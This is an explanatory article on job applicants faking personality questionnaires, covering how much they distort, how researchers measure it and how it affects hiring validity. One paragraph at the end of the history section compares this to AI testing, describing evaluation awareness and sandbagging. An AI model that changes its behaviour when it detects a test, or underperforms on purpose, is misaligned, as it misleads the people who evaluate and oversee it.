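# Faking on personality tests and what it teaches about assessing AI systems

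## What is faking on a personality test?

Faking on a personality test means describing oneself inaccurately in order to gain something, such as a job. Employers have used personality tests since the early twentieth century, and nearly all are questionnaires on which people describe themselves. For most of that time, personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have argued about how common faking is, how much harm it does and how to prevent it.

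### One item and its score

An applicant for an office job reads the statement "I always finish what I start" and has to choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statement is typical. The NEO-PI-R, which *The "g" in Faking* (Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues, 2018) describes as the most frequently used personality test, has an almost identical item: "Once I start a project, I almost always finish it." To answer honestly, the applicant has to think a little about abandoned courses and half-read books. They can choose the answer an employer would like without doing so, and nobody in the room can check whether it is true.

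When people have nothing to gain or lose, their answers spread across the scale. Add Health, a long-running American survey, gave nearly the same statement to 1,116 people. Of these, 12% strongly agreed, 57% agreed, 18% chose the middle and 13% disagreed to some degree. Since most people tick "agree" even when no job is at stake, an applicant who does the same may well be honest, and a single answer is almost no evidence of faking.

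Psychologists call a statement that respondents rate on its own a single-stimulus item, and they call an agreement scale like this one a Likert scale. The item about finishing things is one of a set that measures conscientiousness, which covers organisation, self-discipline and a sense of responsibility. Conscientiousness is one of the "Big Five" broad personality traits. The others are neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood), extraversion (sociability and energy), openness (interest in new ideas and experiences) and agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate).

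Each answer earns one to five points, with the order reversed for statements such as "I often leave jobs half done", and the points add up to a scale score. A scale with eight items gives scores from 8 to 40. A score of 33 means little without knowing how other people score, so publishers supply norms, which describe the scores of a reference group. If that group has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5, then 33 is one standard deviation above the mean, higher than about 84% of the group. This comparison is valid only if the applicant and the reference group answered equally candidly. If the applicant wanted a job and the group had nothing to gain, the comparison makes the applicant's standing look better than it is.

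For this reason, researchers distinguish a high-stakes setting, where the result matters to the respondent, from a low-stakes setting, where it does not. They use answers from settings that give respondents no reason to distort as an honest baseline. Geiger and colleagues concede, however, that people told to be honest may not comply, and they assume only that most anonymous, low-stakes answers are honest.

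Researchers usually express the gap between two settings as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two means divided by a standard deviation. In an invented example, applicants average 30.5 on the scale above and the baseline group averages 28. Then d = (30.5 − 28)/5 = 0.5, and the average applicant scores higher than roughly 69% of the baseline group.

### Which distortions count as faking

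Response distortion is any systematic gap between the answers a person gives and the answers that would describe that person accurately. Faking is response distortion that people produce to get an outcome they want. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, notes that psychologists have no agreed definition of faking, though most see it as motivated behaviour that depends on both the person and the situation.

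Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, list four forms of deliberate faking, taken from earlier work. A fraudulent respondent states the opposite of what he believes about himself. An exaggerator makes the truth sound better than it is. A respondent engaged in self-presentation claims the reputation he intends to earn on the job. A reactive respondent picks whatever answer the organisation seems to want without considering what is true, so it is a stretch to call him a liar. Tett and Simonet still count him as a faker because he defeats the purpose of the test, and that seems the right criterion for an employer.

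Many people sincerely report a flattering view of themselves, which is honest error rather than faking. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, Paulhus (1984) tried to separate this error from deliberate pretence. By the 1980s psychologists had many scales for measuring "socially desirable responding", the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Paulhus gave the common ones to undergraduates and ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups measures according to how they rise and fall together. He found two major factors, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. When he compared anonymous and public conditions, scores in public rose most on the scales most closely tied to impression management, as one would expect if those scales measure behaviour meant for an audience. Paulhus recommended that researchers control for impression management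 in personality reports, but not for self-deception.

Later work calls the honest component self-deceptive enhancement. Items from Paulhus's later questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, show how it differs from impression management. *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession* gives "I always know, why I like certain things" as an item for self-deception, and an admission of sometimes driving too fast as one for impression management. People can sincerely overrate their self-knowledge, but most drivers who deny ever speeding know that they have. A few really never speed, and they are a persistent problem for every scale of this type. The Paulhus lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page acknowledges that researchers have yet to separate style from content in such measures.

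Careless responding and agreement bias also cause errors in test scores, but neither is an attempt to look good. A careless respondent answers without reading. A respondent with an agreement bias tends to agree with any statement, even with both "I always finish what I start" and "I often leave jobs half done". This bias is one of several response styles, which *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* (Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues, 2024) defines as preferences for certain answer categories regardless of content. A faker, by contrast, pays close attention to content, so he agrees with the statement about finishing and rejects the one about leaving jobs half done.

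### Motive, ability and opportunity

Tett and Simonet proposed in earlier work that faking is a kind of performance, and Geiger and colleagues write their model as a product:

Faking performance = opportunity × motivation × ability

Because the terms multiply, faking disappears if any one of them is zero. A person with no interest in the job has no motive to fake, and a person who cannot guess what the employer wants lacks the ability. Opportunity depends on the test. On a personality questionnaire, the best answer is often obvious. Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, compare this with a reasoning test, where wanting the right answer does not help a candidate who cannot work it out.

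*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, a review of questionnaire models, lists influences on people's motivation to fake, including the importance of the outcome, their attitudes to faking, and their beliefs about what other people do. For example, an applicant who thinks everyone else exaggerates has a reason to exaggerate too.

How well someone fakes is different from how much they fake. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" throughout has faked a lot but perhaps not well, because different jobs call for different traits. Geiger and colleagues therefore asked 210 people to fake for three common jobs on two questionnaires, and scored each person by how close they came to an ideal profile derived from the ratings of people who held those jobs. Crystallized intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge, predicted success best. General mental ability and skill at reading emotions had weaker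 effects. This was an instructed faking experiment, in which researchers tell respondents to make the best possible impression, so it measures how well people can fake when asked, not how much real applicants do.

Faking usually takes only modest skill. Seitz and colleagues report that on a Big Five test for applicants to bank apprenticeships, stronger agreement looked more desirable for 87.5% of the items. On the remaining items, a candidate has to notice that moderate agreement, or even disagreement, looks better.

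### What faking can spoil

Complaints about faking often fail to separate the worry that the test will predict badly from the worry that it will measure the wrong thing. The first is about criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as supervisors' performance ratings. Researchers normally report it as a correlation. The second is about construct validity, which is how far the score reflects the attribute it is meant to measure.

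Tett and Simonet give the example of a firm that hires wedding consultants. The work involves schedules, budgets and menus, so the firm tests applicants for conscientiousness and expects high scorers to do well. If every applicant faked by adding the same number of points, and the scale had no upper limit, the ranking would stay the same. But people fake by different amounts, and those whose honest answers are already near the top of a five-point scale have little room to raise them. Faking therefore changes the order of some applicants at the top of the list, and the scores reflect both conscientiousness and whatever makes people fake more or fake better, perhaps ambition or intelligence.

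Whether faking hurts prediction depends on what else the faked scores reflect. If ambition makes applicants both exaggerate and work harder, their faked scores could predict performance as well as honest ones would, or better, even though they measure conscientiousness less well. Tett and Simonet hold that such a test has still failed, because the employer no longer knows what it measures. An employer who cares only about prediction might not mind, but would be relying on a link between faking and good work that may not hold for the next job or the next pool of applicants.

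### The probability of an answer

A total score gives no account of how a person arrives at each answer. Item response theory (IRT) supplies one, in the form of statistical models that give the probability of every answer. The two-parameter model deals with items that allow two answers, here "agree" and "disagree":

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a person agrees. Theta (θ) is the person's latent trait, which the model infers from the answers because it can't be observed directly. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The parameter b is the item's "difficulty", a term from ability testing. *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models' ability to recover item parameters* explains that, for a personality item, b is the trait level at which a person has a 50% chance of agreeing. The parameter a, the discrimination, sets how steeply the probability rises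 around that point.

Let "I always finish what I start" have a = 1.5 and b = −0.7. With these values, about seven people in ten would agree, close to the share in the Add Health survey. Both values are also ordinary for a self-report item. *The Schizotypal Ambivalence Scale*, an IRT analysis of a questionnaire about mixed feelings, reports values of a from 1.01 to 1.64 and of b from −0.78 to 1.51. An applicant whose conscientiousness is one standard deviation below the mean has θ = −1, so θ − b = −0.3 and a(θ − b) = −0.45. Since exp(0.45) is about 1.57, the probability that this applicant agrees when answering honestly is P = 1/2.57, or 0.39.

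If the same applicant answers as a highly conscientious person at θ = 1 would, the probability of agreeing rises to 0.93. If the applicant does this on every item, the model will estimate θ to be near 1, and the answers will be indistinguishable from those of a person who really is at 1. Any method that looks for faking in the answers alone can therefore work only when fakers imitate such a person imperfectly.

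### A short history

During the First World War, the psychologist Robert Woodworth and a colleague assembled 116 yes-or-no questions, the Personal Data Sheet, to screen American recruits for mental instability. According to *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, a textbook chapter, test developers of that period assumed that people would answer properly. The chapter traces the first check on answers to the Humm-Wadsworth Temperament Scale, a 1935 test for industry. Its developers counted how often a person answered "No" to the 318 questions, accepted a total between 145 and 193, and rejected anything below 132 or above 214. This would catch someone who denied nearly everything, but would probably miss someone who denied only the damaging things.

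Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley went further with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which they introduced in 1940 for psychiatric diagnosis. They distrusted their intuitions about what an answer meant, so they kept an item only if patients with a given diagnosis answered it differently from people without one. They also tried to measure candour with validity scales, which are sets of items meant to show whether the other answers can be trusted. One of these, the Lie scale, has 15 items about conduct so virtuous that few people can truthfully claim much of it.

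In 1953 Allen Edwards compared how desirable people judged a statement to be with how many people said it was true of them, and found that the two were closely correlated. *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, a later attempt to repeat the finding with modern tests, describes the correlations in the classic studies as very high. This means that a high score can come from the trait or from a wish to look good, and testers cannot tell which from the score alone. The correlation does not prove that respondents lie, because desirable behaviour may be common.

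The use of personality tests in hiring had meanwhile faced a different objection. In 1965 Robert Guion and Richard Gottier reviewed twelve years of published studies and concluded that they could not, in good conscience, recommend personality measures for most employment decisions. That view held for about 25 years. In 1991, two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that personality scores did predict job performance to a useful degree. Morgeson and colleagues point out that the correlations were much like those in earlier reviews, but the researchers now emphasized estimates corrected for statistical imperfections in the data. Employers and researchers returned to the tests, and faking became a pressing question again.

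Morgeson and colleagues were part of the backlash. Their article grew out of a 2004 panel of five former journal editors, one of whom, Michael Campion, had found 112 articles on faking. Virtually all of the 39 that tested whether people can distort their scores found that they can. Eight studies found that faking damages criterion validity, and ten found no effect. The editors concluded that employers cannot avoid faking on self-report tests, and that the tests' low validity might be the larger problem. Some of the editors almost welcomed faking. John Hollenbeck questioned how someone who couldn't fake a questionnaire could smile all day working at Disney, and Kevin Murphy worried more about applicants who know the expected answer but fail to give it.

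Ones and colleagues (2007) answered in *In support of personality assessment in organizational settings* that many professionally developed tests usefully predict performance and that abandoning them would be counterproductive. The editors replied with *Are we getting fooled again*. The dispute remains open, and in 2021 Tett and Simonet were still arguing against what they call the "faking is good" position.

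Tests of artificial intelligence have the same problem. Researchers give personality questionnaires to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers test the models' abilities and conduct on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As with an applicant's score, the result is useful only if behaviour in the test resembles behaviour afterwards. Language models can often detect that a prompt is part of a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that adapts its answers accordingly may look safer, more agreeable or less capable than it is in ordinary use. Strategic underperformance on an evaluation, which hides what a model can do, is called sandbagging. Whether language models have anything like an applicant's motive to fake is much less clear than whether they have the ability and the opportunity.

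## How much do job applicants distort their answers?

On average, job applicants describe themselves somewhat more favourably than people with nothing at stake. The gap is largest, at just under half a standard deviation, for conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). One study that retested individual applicants found that 30 to 50% of them had raised their scores. Another, with over 5,000 applicants, concluded that faking is not a significant problem in hiring. Nobody can observe the answers an applicant would have given honestly, so every study has to use a substitute for them, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of substitute.

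### What people can do when asked

In instructed faking experiments, researchers ask volunteers to fake their answers, then compare these with honest answers from the same people or a second group. Joseph Rosse of the University of Colorado cites a 1995 meta-analysis of such experiments by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin, which found that faking raised scores by nearly half a standard deviation. Geiger and colleagues note that participants in these experiments raise their scores on all of the Big Five traits by similar amounts, whereas real applicants fake more subtly and fake different traits for different jobs.

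These experiments are a poor guide to how much applicants fake, because the instruction to fake removes most reasons for holding back. A volunteer who exaggerates on request isn't lying to anyone, can't lose a job offer by overdoing it, and won't end up in an unsuitable job. The instruction also gives everyone roughly the same motive, whereas real applicants' motives depend on many personal and situational factors, as Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021) point out in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores in selection situations*. The experimental figure isn't a fully reliable upper limit either, since a volunteer with nothing to gain may put less thought into the task than someone who badly needs the work.

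### Applicants compared with other people

A more realistic approach is to compare real applicants' scores with those of non-applicants. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 such studies. Applicants scored higher on conscientiousness (d = 0.45), emotional stability (0.44), openness (0.13) and extraversion (0.11). If scores follow a normal curve, the average applicant scores higher than about 67% of non-applicants on conscientiousness, but only about 54% on extraversion. These gaps were smaller than those Viswesvaran and Ones found in experiments.

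The largest gaps are on the two traits that almost any employer would want, which suggests that applicants don't simply tick whatever sounds nice. If they did, all the traits should rise together, as they do in the laboratory. For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits changed substantially, and Birkeland and colleagues take this to mean that applicants distort the traits they think the job requires. They also found larger gaps on questionnaires that measure the Big Five directly than on those that measure them indirectly.

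These studies compare different people, however, and the groups may differ for reasons other than faking. Outgoing people may be more likely to apply for sales jobs, in which case some of the gap in extraversion would be real. The comparison can also understate faking. When the comparison group is current employees, the firm may have hired them partly for being conscientious, so their honest scores may be higher than those of the applicant pool. Pooling 33 studies does not remove these biases unless they happen to cancel out.

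An average also doesn't show how many people fake. A gap of 0.45 standard deviations could arise because every applicant adds 0.45, or because 30% of them add 1.5 and the rest answer honestly. Only unequal faking changes the ranking of applicants, and researchers have to follow individuals to detect it.

### The same people tested twice

Some researchers test the same people both as applicants and in a setting where the result has no consequences, so that differences between the kinds of people who apply and the kinds who don't cannot explain the result. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies of this kind. People scored moderately higher as applicants, and their scores varied slightly less, as one would expect if many of them were moving towards the top of the scale.

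Applicant scores were higher, relative to low-stakes scores, in studies that tested people first as applicants than in studies that used the opposite order. The studies that began with the application also found less agreement between the two rankings of the same people. One plausible reason is that people who have already answered candidly remember some of their answers and hesitate to contradict them. Most job applicants have not just answered the same test candidly, so the studies that began with the application are probably the better guide to ordinary hiring.

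Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, contacted people who had applied for a job and asked them to complete the same personality measure again, this time honestly. Between 30% and 50% had scored higher as applicants, and the applicants' ranking changed enough to affect who would have got the job.

The estimate is a range because no test gives exactly the same score twice, and the researchers had to decide how large a rise counts as faking. The invented conscientiousness scale from the previous section, with its standard deviation of 5, can show what this decision involves. Suppose that its reliability is 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and 20% is measurement error. For a person who has not changed at all, the difference between two scores then has a standard error of

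5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.80)) ≈ 3.2 points

A rise in score counts as faking if it exceeds 6.2 points with a 95% confidence interval, or 3.2 points with a 68% interval. The looser rule would wrongly count about 16% of people who had answered the same way both times. The stricter rule would wrongly count only 2.5%, but would miss an applicant who had added five points on purpose. Any percentage of "fakers" therefore depends partly on the threshold the researcher picks, and no threshold cleanly separates fakers from non-fakers.

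Retesting has other weaknesses. People have to agree to take the test again, and those who exaggerated most may be the least willing. Some may also repeat their exaggerated answers even when told that the retest has no consequences, especially if they now work for the firm. Both problems would make the estimate too low. Even so, retesting comes closest to measuring what an employer wants to know, and a figure of 30 to 50% fits the averages reasonably well. To produce a mean gain of 0.45 standard deviations across all applicants, fakers would have to raise their scores by an average of 1.5 standard deviations if they were 30% of applicants, or 0.9 if they were half.

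### Applicants who try again

By contrast, Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007) concluded in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection* that faking is not a significant problem in real selection settings. They studied 5,266 people who took a five-factor personality test when applying for a job and were rejected. Six months later, these people reapplied for the same job and took the test again. On any given scale, 5.2% or fewer improved their scores, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Only three people changed on all five scales by more than a 95% confidence threshold.

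Robert Hogan, one of the three, later made a stronger claim on the website of Hogan Assessments, the company behind the test. He wrote that people "can't or don't fake their answers". He reasons that applicants who had been turned down would surely have tried to do better the second time, so if their scores stayed the same, they were either unable or unwilling to fake.

The first half of that claim is hard to accept, because volunteers easily raise their scores when asked to. The second half assumes that applicants answered the first test honestly. They wanted the job both times, so the study has no scores from a time when they had no reason to exaggerate. Someone who exaggerated by the same amount on both tests would show no change, just like someone who was honest on both. The data do count against the narrower idea that rejection leads many applicants to start faking or to fake more. Rejection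 may not have given them much reason to, since they could as easily have blamed the interview or the competition as the personality test.

Scores are not always stable among people who reapply. *Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects*, a study of candidates who repeat the selection process, reports that those with low first scores on several subscales gained more than one standard deviation. Part of this must be regression to the mean, because a very low score is often partly due to bad luck, which is unlikely to recur. But if two administrations of a test correlate at 0.8, regression should raise the score of a person who starts two standard deviations below the mean by only about 0.4 standard deviations. Gains of more than one standard deviation suggest that some low scorers had changed how they answered. Low scorers also have the most room to improve, and a study that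 looks at all reapplicants together can easily miss their gains.

Hogan and colleagues found that measures of social skill, social desirability and integrity predicted the score changes among the few applicants whose scores had changed by more than measurement error. These measures would not have predicted the changes if the changes were random.

### Asking applicants directly

Researchers can also simply ask people whether they faked, provided that nobody can use the answer against them. The randomised response technique offers that protection. König, Langer and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Predictors of Differences in Interview Faking Between Countries*, used it with students and recent graduates, asking about their latest job application and interview. In most of the 20 countries, each respondent rolled a die before answering a statement such as "When applying for the job, I exaggerated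 my skills to my benefit." Anyone who rolled a 1 or 2 had to tick "true" regardless of the facts, and everyone else had to answer truthfully. A tick therefore reveals nothing certain about the person who made it, but the researchers can still work out the rate for the group. If π is the share of people who really did exaggerate, the share who tick "true" will be

λ = 1/3 + (2/3)π, and so π = (3λ − 1)/2

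If 60% tick "true", for example, the estimate is that 40% exaggerated.

The American figures came from an earlier survey by Donovan, Dwight and Hurtz (2003), which used a random list of ones and zeros instead of a die. Its 221 respondents had an average age of 19. An estimated 62% had played down their negative attributes and 56% had exaggerated their positive ones. Fewer had claimed experience they did not have (23%) or made up information outright (17%). The American rate averages 39% across all eleven statements, compared with 22% for the 20 countries together. People evidently find it much easier to exaggerate or play down facts than to invent them, and an applicant can fake answers on a personality test's rating scale without inventing anything.

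Seitz and colleagues give a lower American figure, writing that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their positive attributes. They credit it to König, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2011), in *Applicants' Self‐presentational Behavior across Cultures*. That study collected new data in Iceland and Switzerland, found significantly less self-presentation there than in the US, and took its American results from earlier published work. The 56% in the 2020 article is the safer figure to use because it comes directly from the survey by Donovan and colleagues.

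Rates of faking differ widely between countries. Only 6% of the Swiss respondents had exaggerated their positive attributes, compared with 54% of the Canadians and 57% of the Fijians. König and his colleagues expected more faking in poorer countries and in those with high unemployment, but found almost no relationship with either. Faking was correlated with income inequality (r = 0.53 across 19 countries), perhaps because people have more to gain from a good job where incomes are more unequal. With so few countries, inequality is only a possible cause.

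Some of the national differences may come from the method itself. The technique works only if people who roll a 1 or 2 tick "true" as instructed, which is uncomfortable when the statement is about having fabricated information. If one person in ten had fabricated something, but one in five of those who rolled a 1 or 2 refused to tick, the estimate would be exactly zero. The published table contains many zeros. In Georgia, where several of the estimates are zero, the researchers excluded 202 people who admitted they had not fully followed the instructions, and kept 232. The questions also cover applications and interviews in general, so even a perfect survey of this kind would measure willingness to embellish, not the amount of faking on a personality test.

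### Who fakes well

If applicants distort their answers by different amounts, it matters which ones benefit. Many theories of faking predict that the more intelligent applicants will, because a faker has to work out what the employer wants and which end of each scale matches it. Earlier studies of this prediction disagreed. Schilling and colleagues could not simply pool them, because fewer than 20% of the laboratory studies reported how faking related to cognitive ability, and researchers had measured faking in incompatible ways.

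They used an indirect test instead. Outside job selection, intelligence has almost no correlation with most personality scores. If more intelligent applicants fake more successfully, a correlation should appear when a job is at stake. The analysis covered 115 samples with 46,265 people. The researchers left out seven enormous samples that would have raised the total to nearly 2.3 million and dominated the results, but they found much the same pattern with those samples included. The table gives the correlations between cognitive ability and each trait, corrected for measurement error and for the limited range of ability in some samples.

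| Trait | No selection | Real selection | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The prediction holds, but the effect is much stronger in the laboratory, where participants either pretend to apply for a job or fake on instruction. This fits the idea that an experiment gives everyone a similar motive, so differences in ability show more clearly. Among real applicants the correlations are small, and for agreeableness and openness they are hard to distinguish from those among people who aren't being assessed for a job. For conscientiousness the correlation is 0.08, so intelligence accounts for less than 1% of the variation in applicants' scores. This should partly reassure employers who worry that a personality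 test has become a disguised intelligence test.

It is less clear which kind of intelligence helps. Schilling and colleagues expected verbal tests to show the strongest link, since a faker has to understand the items well, but the link was stronger for nonverbal tests. For conscientiousness, the correlation was −0.05 with verbal tests and 0.09 with nonverbal ones. For emotional stability, it was 0.04 and 0.18. This fits poorly with the finding by Geiger and colleagues that acquired knowledge helps fakers most.

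The two studies measure success differently, which may explain the conflict. Schilling and colleagues looked at whether bright people get higher scores, while Geiger and colleagues measured how close people came to a job's ideal profile. That profile may call for a middling score on some traits, and knowing what different jobs involve should help more with matching it than with getting high scores. To find the ideal profiles, Geiger and colleagues started with O*NET, an American occupational database that holds ratings on a 16-item questionnaire from people who do each job. O*NET has no ratings for the much longer NEO-PI-R, so the researchers asked 151 people to answer both questionnaires honestly and used the relationship between the two sets of answers to convert the profiles to the NEO-PI-R.

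Many applicants also misunderstand how the tests are scored. On a standard questionnaire, the most effective way to fake is to choose the most favourable option every time. *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?* (König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu, 2017) describes earlier interviews in which some applicants thought that employers might prefer the middle of the scale because extreme answers could look obstinate. Others thought that the test checked their consistency. An applicant who believes this may be reluctant to fake an item after answering a similar one honestly.

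To find out how much such beliefs hold people back, the researchers gave 187 Swiss management assistants a job advertisement that asked for all five traits. They told everyone that "strongly agree" is the best answer to a statement about a desirable trait. Half of the participants also read a short explanation that testers simply average the items on each scale, while the other half read an irrelevant text about other selection tests. Everyone then completed a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as if applying for the job, with 50 Swiss francs for the best 5%. Half an hour later, they completed it again honestly.

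The group told about the averaging, in two paragraphs of accurate information, faked more on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The effect on conscientiousness was medium-sized, similar to the effects of coaching and training in earlier studies. The application was simulated, because informing only some real applicants would have given them an unfair advantage. The result still suggests that current estimates of faking depend partly on applicants' ignorance of how the tests work, and could rise if more of them looked it up. Even the informed participants rarely reached the maximum score, perhaps because some misjudged which answer was favourable and others thought it wrong to go that far.

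## Does faking lead to worse hiring decisions?

Faking makes personality tests worse at predicting job performance, though they keep some of their value. Two meta-analyses from 2025 estimated that faking lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance by between a quarter and more than half, compared with honest answers. For decades before that, many psychologists thought the reduction was close to zero, and some argued that being good at faking is a reason to hire someone.

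### The case that faking hardly matters

In the best-known defence of the tests, *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) called the issue a red herring. They pooled studies that used social desirability scales and found that scores on these scales did not predict job performance. Statistically removing social desirability from Big Five scores did not change how well those scores predicted performance. If a wish to look good had been distorting the scores, one might expect removing it to improve the predictions.

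However, this test could hardly have detected the problem. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, found that applicants' scores on an impression management scale correlated at 0.43, on average, with their scores for conscientiousness. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with performance and that impression management has no relation to performance at all. Removing everything the two scales share would then raise the correlation with performance to

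0.20 / √(1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.22

Few studies are large enough to distinguish 0.22 from 0.20. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss themselves found that social desirability scales also measure real differences in conscientiousness and emotional stability. The correction therefore removes some of the trait along with the faking.

A large study of military personnel by Hough and colleagues in 1990 also supported the view that faking does little harm. But Rosse and colleagues point out that the personnel took the test after they had been sworn in, when they were no longer competing for a place.

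### How a correlation can miss the damage

A correlation describes the whole pool of applicants, but an employer hires only from the top of it. Suppose that honest scores follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A quarter of the applicants, spread evenly across the honest scores, add one standard deviation by faking. To hire the top 10%, the employer needs a cut-off c that satisfies

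0.75 × P(Z > c) + 0.25 × P(Z > c − 1) = 0.10

where Z is a standard normal score. The solution is c ≈ 1.66. Honest applicants need a score of 1.66 to get the job, and 4.8% of them have one. Fakers need an honest score of only 0.66, and 25.5% of them have that. Fakers therefore take 0.25 × 0.255 / 0.10 of the jobs, or about 64%. The same calculation for an employer who hires half the applicants gives a much smaller share.

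| | Top 10% hired | Top half hired |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score | 1.66 | 0.23 |
| Honest applicants who pass | 4.8% | 40.7% |
| Fakers who pass | 25.5% | 77.8% |
| Fakers as a share of those hired | 64% | 39% |
| Hires who would have missed out if everyone had been honest | 39% | 14% |

Across all applicants, observed and honest scores still correlate at 0.92. If honest scores correlate at 0.20 with performance, and faking is unrelated to performance, observed scores correlate with it at 0.18. A researcher comparing an honest group with a partly faking one would need tens of thousands of people in each to detect that difference reliably. Among the top 10%, however, observed and honest scores correlate at only about 0.62, so the test is much worse at ranking the people the employer is choosing between.

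Faking harms the employer only slightly, because the fakers it hires have honest scores that average 1.26, well above the typical applicant's. Across everyone hired, the mean honest score falls from 1.75 to 1.56, which lowers average performance by only 0.04 standard deviations if honest scores correlate 0.20 with performance. Faking mostly harms the honest applicants who would otherwise have been hired. Both camps can therefore be right about this example, because faking changes a large share of the hiring decisions but barely lowers the average quality of the hires.

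Rosse and colleagues found a similar concentration at the top among people applying to a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort, mostly for seasonal jobs such as housekeeper or front desk clerk. They called an applicant's distortion extreme if the impression management score was at least three standard deviations above the mean for current employees. Of the 162 applicants with complete data, 13% met this definition. When they ranked the applicants by conscientiousness score, the extreme group made up 23% of the top half, 56% of the top 10% and seven of the top eight people.

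Eight people is a tiny group, and the ranking doesn't show whom the firm hired, because it also used an ability test and an interview. A high impression management score also doesn't prove faking. Among the employees, who had much less reason to exaggerate, impression management still rose with conscientiousness, though less steeply. Some of the overlap at the top must therefore come from people who really are unusually well behaved.

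### Following people into the job

Griffith and colleagues' study of retested applicants found that faking changed who would have got the job, but it didn't measure how well anyone then worked. *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* (Donovan, Dwight and Schneider, 2014) measured both faking and job performance. The researchers compared the answers that 162 people gave when applying for pharmaceutical sales jobs with those they gave after they were hired. About half had faked on at least one dimension. The researchers also collected results from sales training and, five months later, sales figures. The fakers performed worse than the others.

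Faking lets people get hired with less of the trait. In the worked example, the fakers who are hired have a mean honest score of 1.26, against 2.08 for the honest hires. If the trait matters for the job, fakers will do worse on average even if their faking has no effect on their work. Their worse performance therefore doesn't have to mean that dishonest people make bad salespeople.

Experiments can rule out other differences between fakers and honest respondents. Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton (2003) gave participants an incentive to fake instead of telling them to fake. Their scores predicted performance less well than the scores of people who had no incentive.

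### Eighty paired comparisons

The most direct way to measure the loss from faking is to compare how well the same kind of test predicts an outcome when people are honest and when they have a reason to fake. *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) gathers 80 pairs of samples that allow this comparison. The people with a reason to fake were real applicants in 25 pairs and participants instructed to fake in the other 55.

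Across the Big Five traits, the correlation with the outcome was 0.05 to 0.08 lower in the motivated samples, or between 64% and 72% of the honest correlation. The drop was largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits on which applicants inflate their scores most. Speer and colleagues found a drop among real applicants as well as in the experiments, including when the outcome was a manager's rating of job performance. It appeared whether or not the trait was relevant to the job, and whether or not the work called for impression management, but its size varied with the type of outcome.

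A fall of 0.05 matters because the correlations are small to begin with. If honest scores correlate at 0.20 with performance, an employer who hires the top 10% of scorers can expect them to perform 0.35 standard deviations better than people picked at random. If the test keeps 68% of its validity, that advantage falls to 0.24, and the employer loses about a third of the benefit of testing.

These results contradict the claim that faking leaves criterion validity intact. Both kinds of evidence show a loss of validity, which is hard to explain unless faking causes at least part of it. Either kind would be weak alone, since instructed faking is extreme and real applicants may differ from honest respondents in other ways. Defenders of the tests are still right that faking doesn't make them useless. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a review by Dunlop, Xia and Anglim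 (2025), similarly concludes that validity declines but useful prediction remains.

The loss is also far larger than the 8% in the worked example, which assumed that fakers were spread evenly across the range of honest scores. Since people with low honest scores can raise their scores the most, Tett and Simonet expect the biggest fakers to be the people the employer least wants. Faking concentrated among low scorers changes the ranking more than the same amount of faking spread evenly.

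A second meta-analysis, which Tett co-authored, also found a loss, but the size of the loss is uncertain. *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) first compared unmatched studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 in 20 low-stakes samples and 0.13 in 215 high-stakes ones. In matched studies the gap was much wider, 0.27 against 0.12. There is little doubt about how well applicants' scores predict, because the two high-stakes figures almost agree, but the low-stakes figures differ enough to leave it uncertain how well honest scores would have predicted.

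### Why studies of current employees mislead

Many firms check a personality test by giving it to their own staff and correlating the scores with performance ratings from about the same time. This method, called concurrent validation, is quick and cheap, but it tends to overstate how well the test will predict applicants' job performance.

The main reason is that employees with secure jobs have little to gain from a flattering answer. Their scores, and the correlation of those scores with performance, are therefore closer to what honest answers would produce. When the firm uses the test for hiring, it applies that correlation to scores that contain much more faking. A concurrent study also leaves out the delay between the test and the work. An applicant's score has to predict performance months or years later, and starting a new job can itself change someone's personality.

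Employees are also a selected group with a narrower range of scores, which lowers correlations. But studies of applicants have a restricted range too, because a firm can only rate the performance of the applicants it hires, so the narrower range among employees doesn't cancel the problem.

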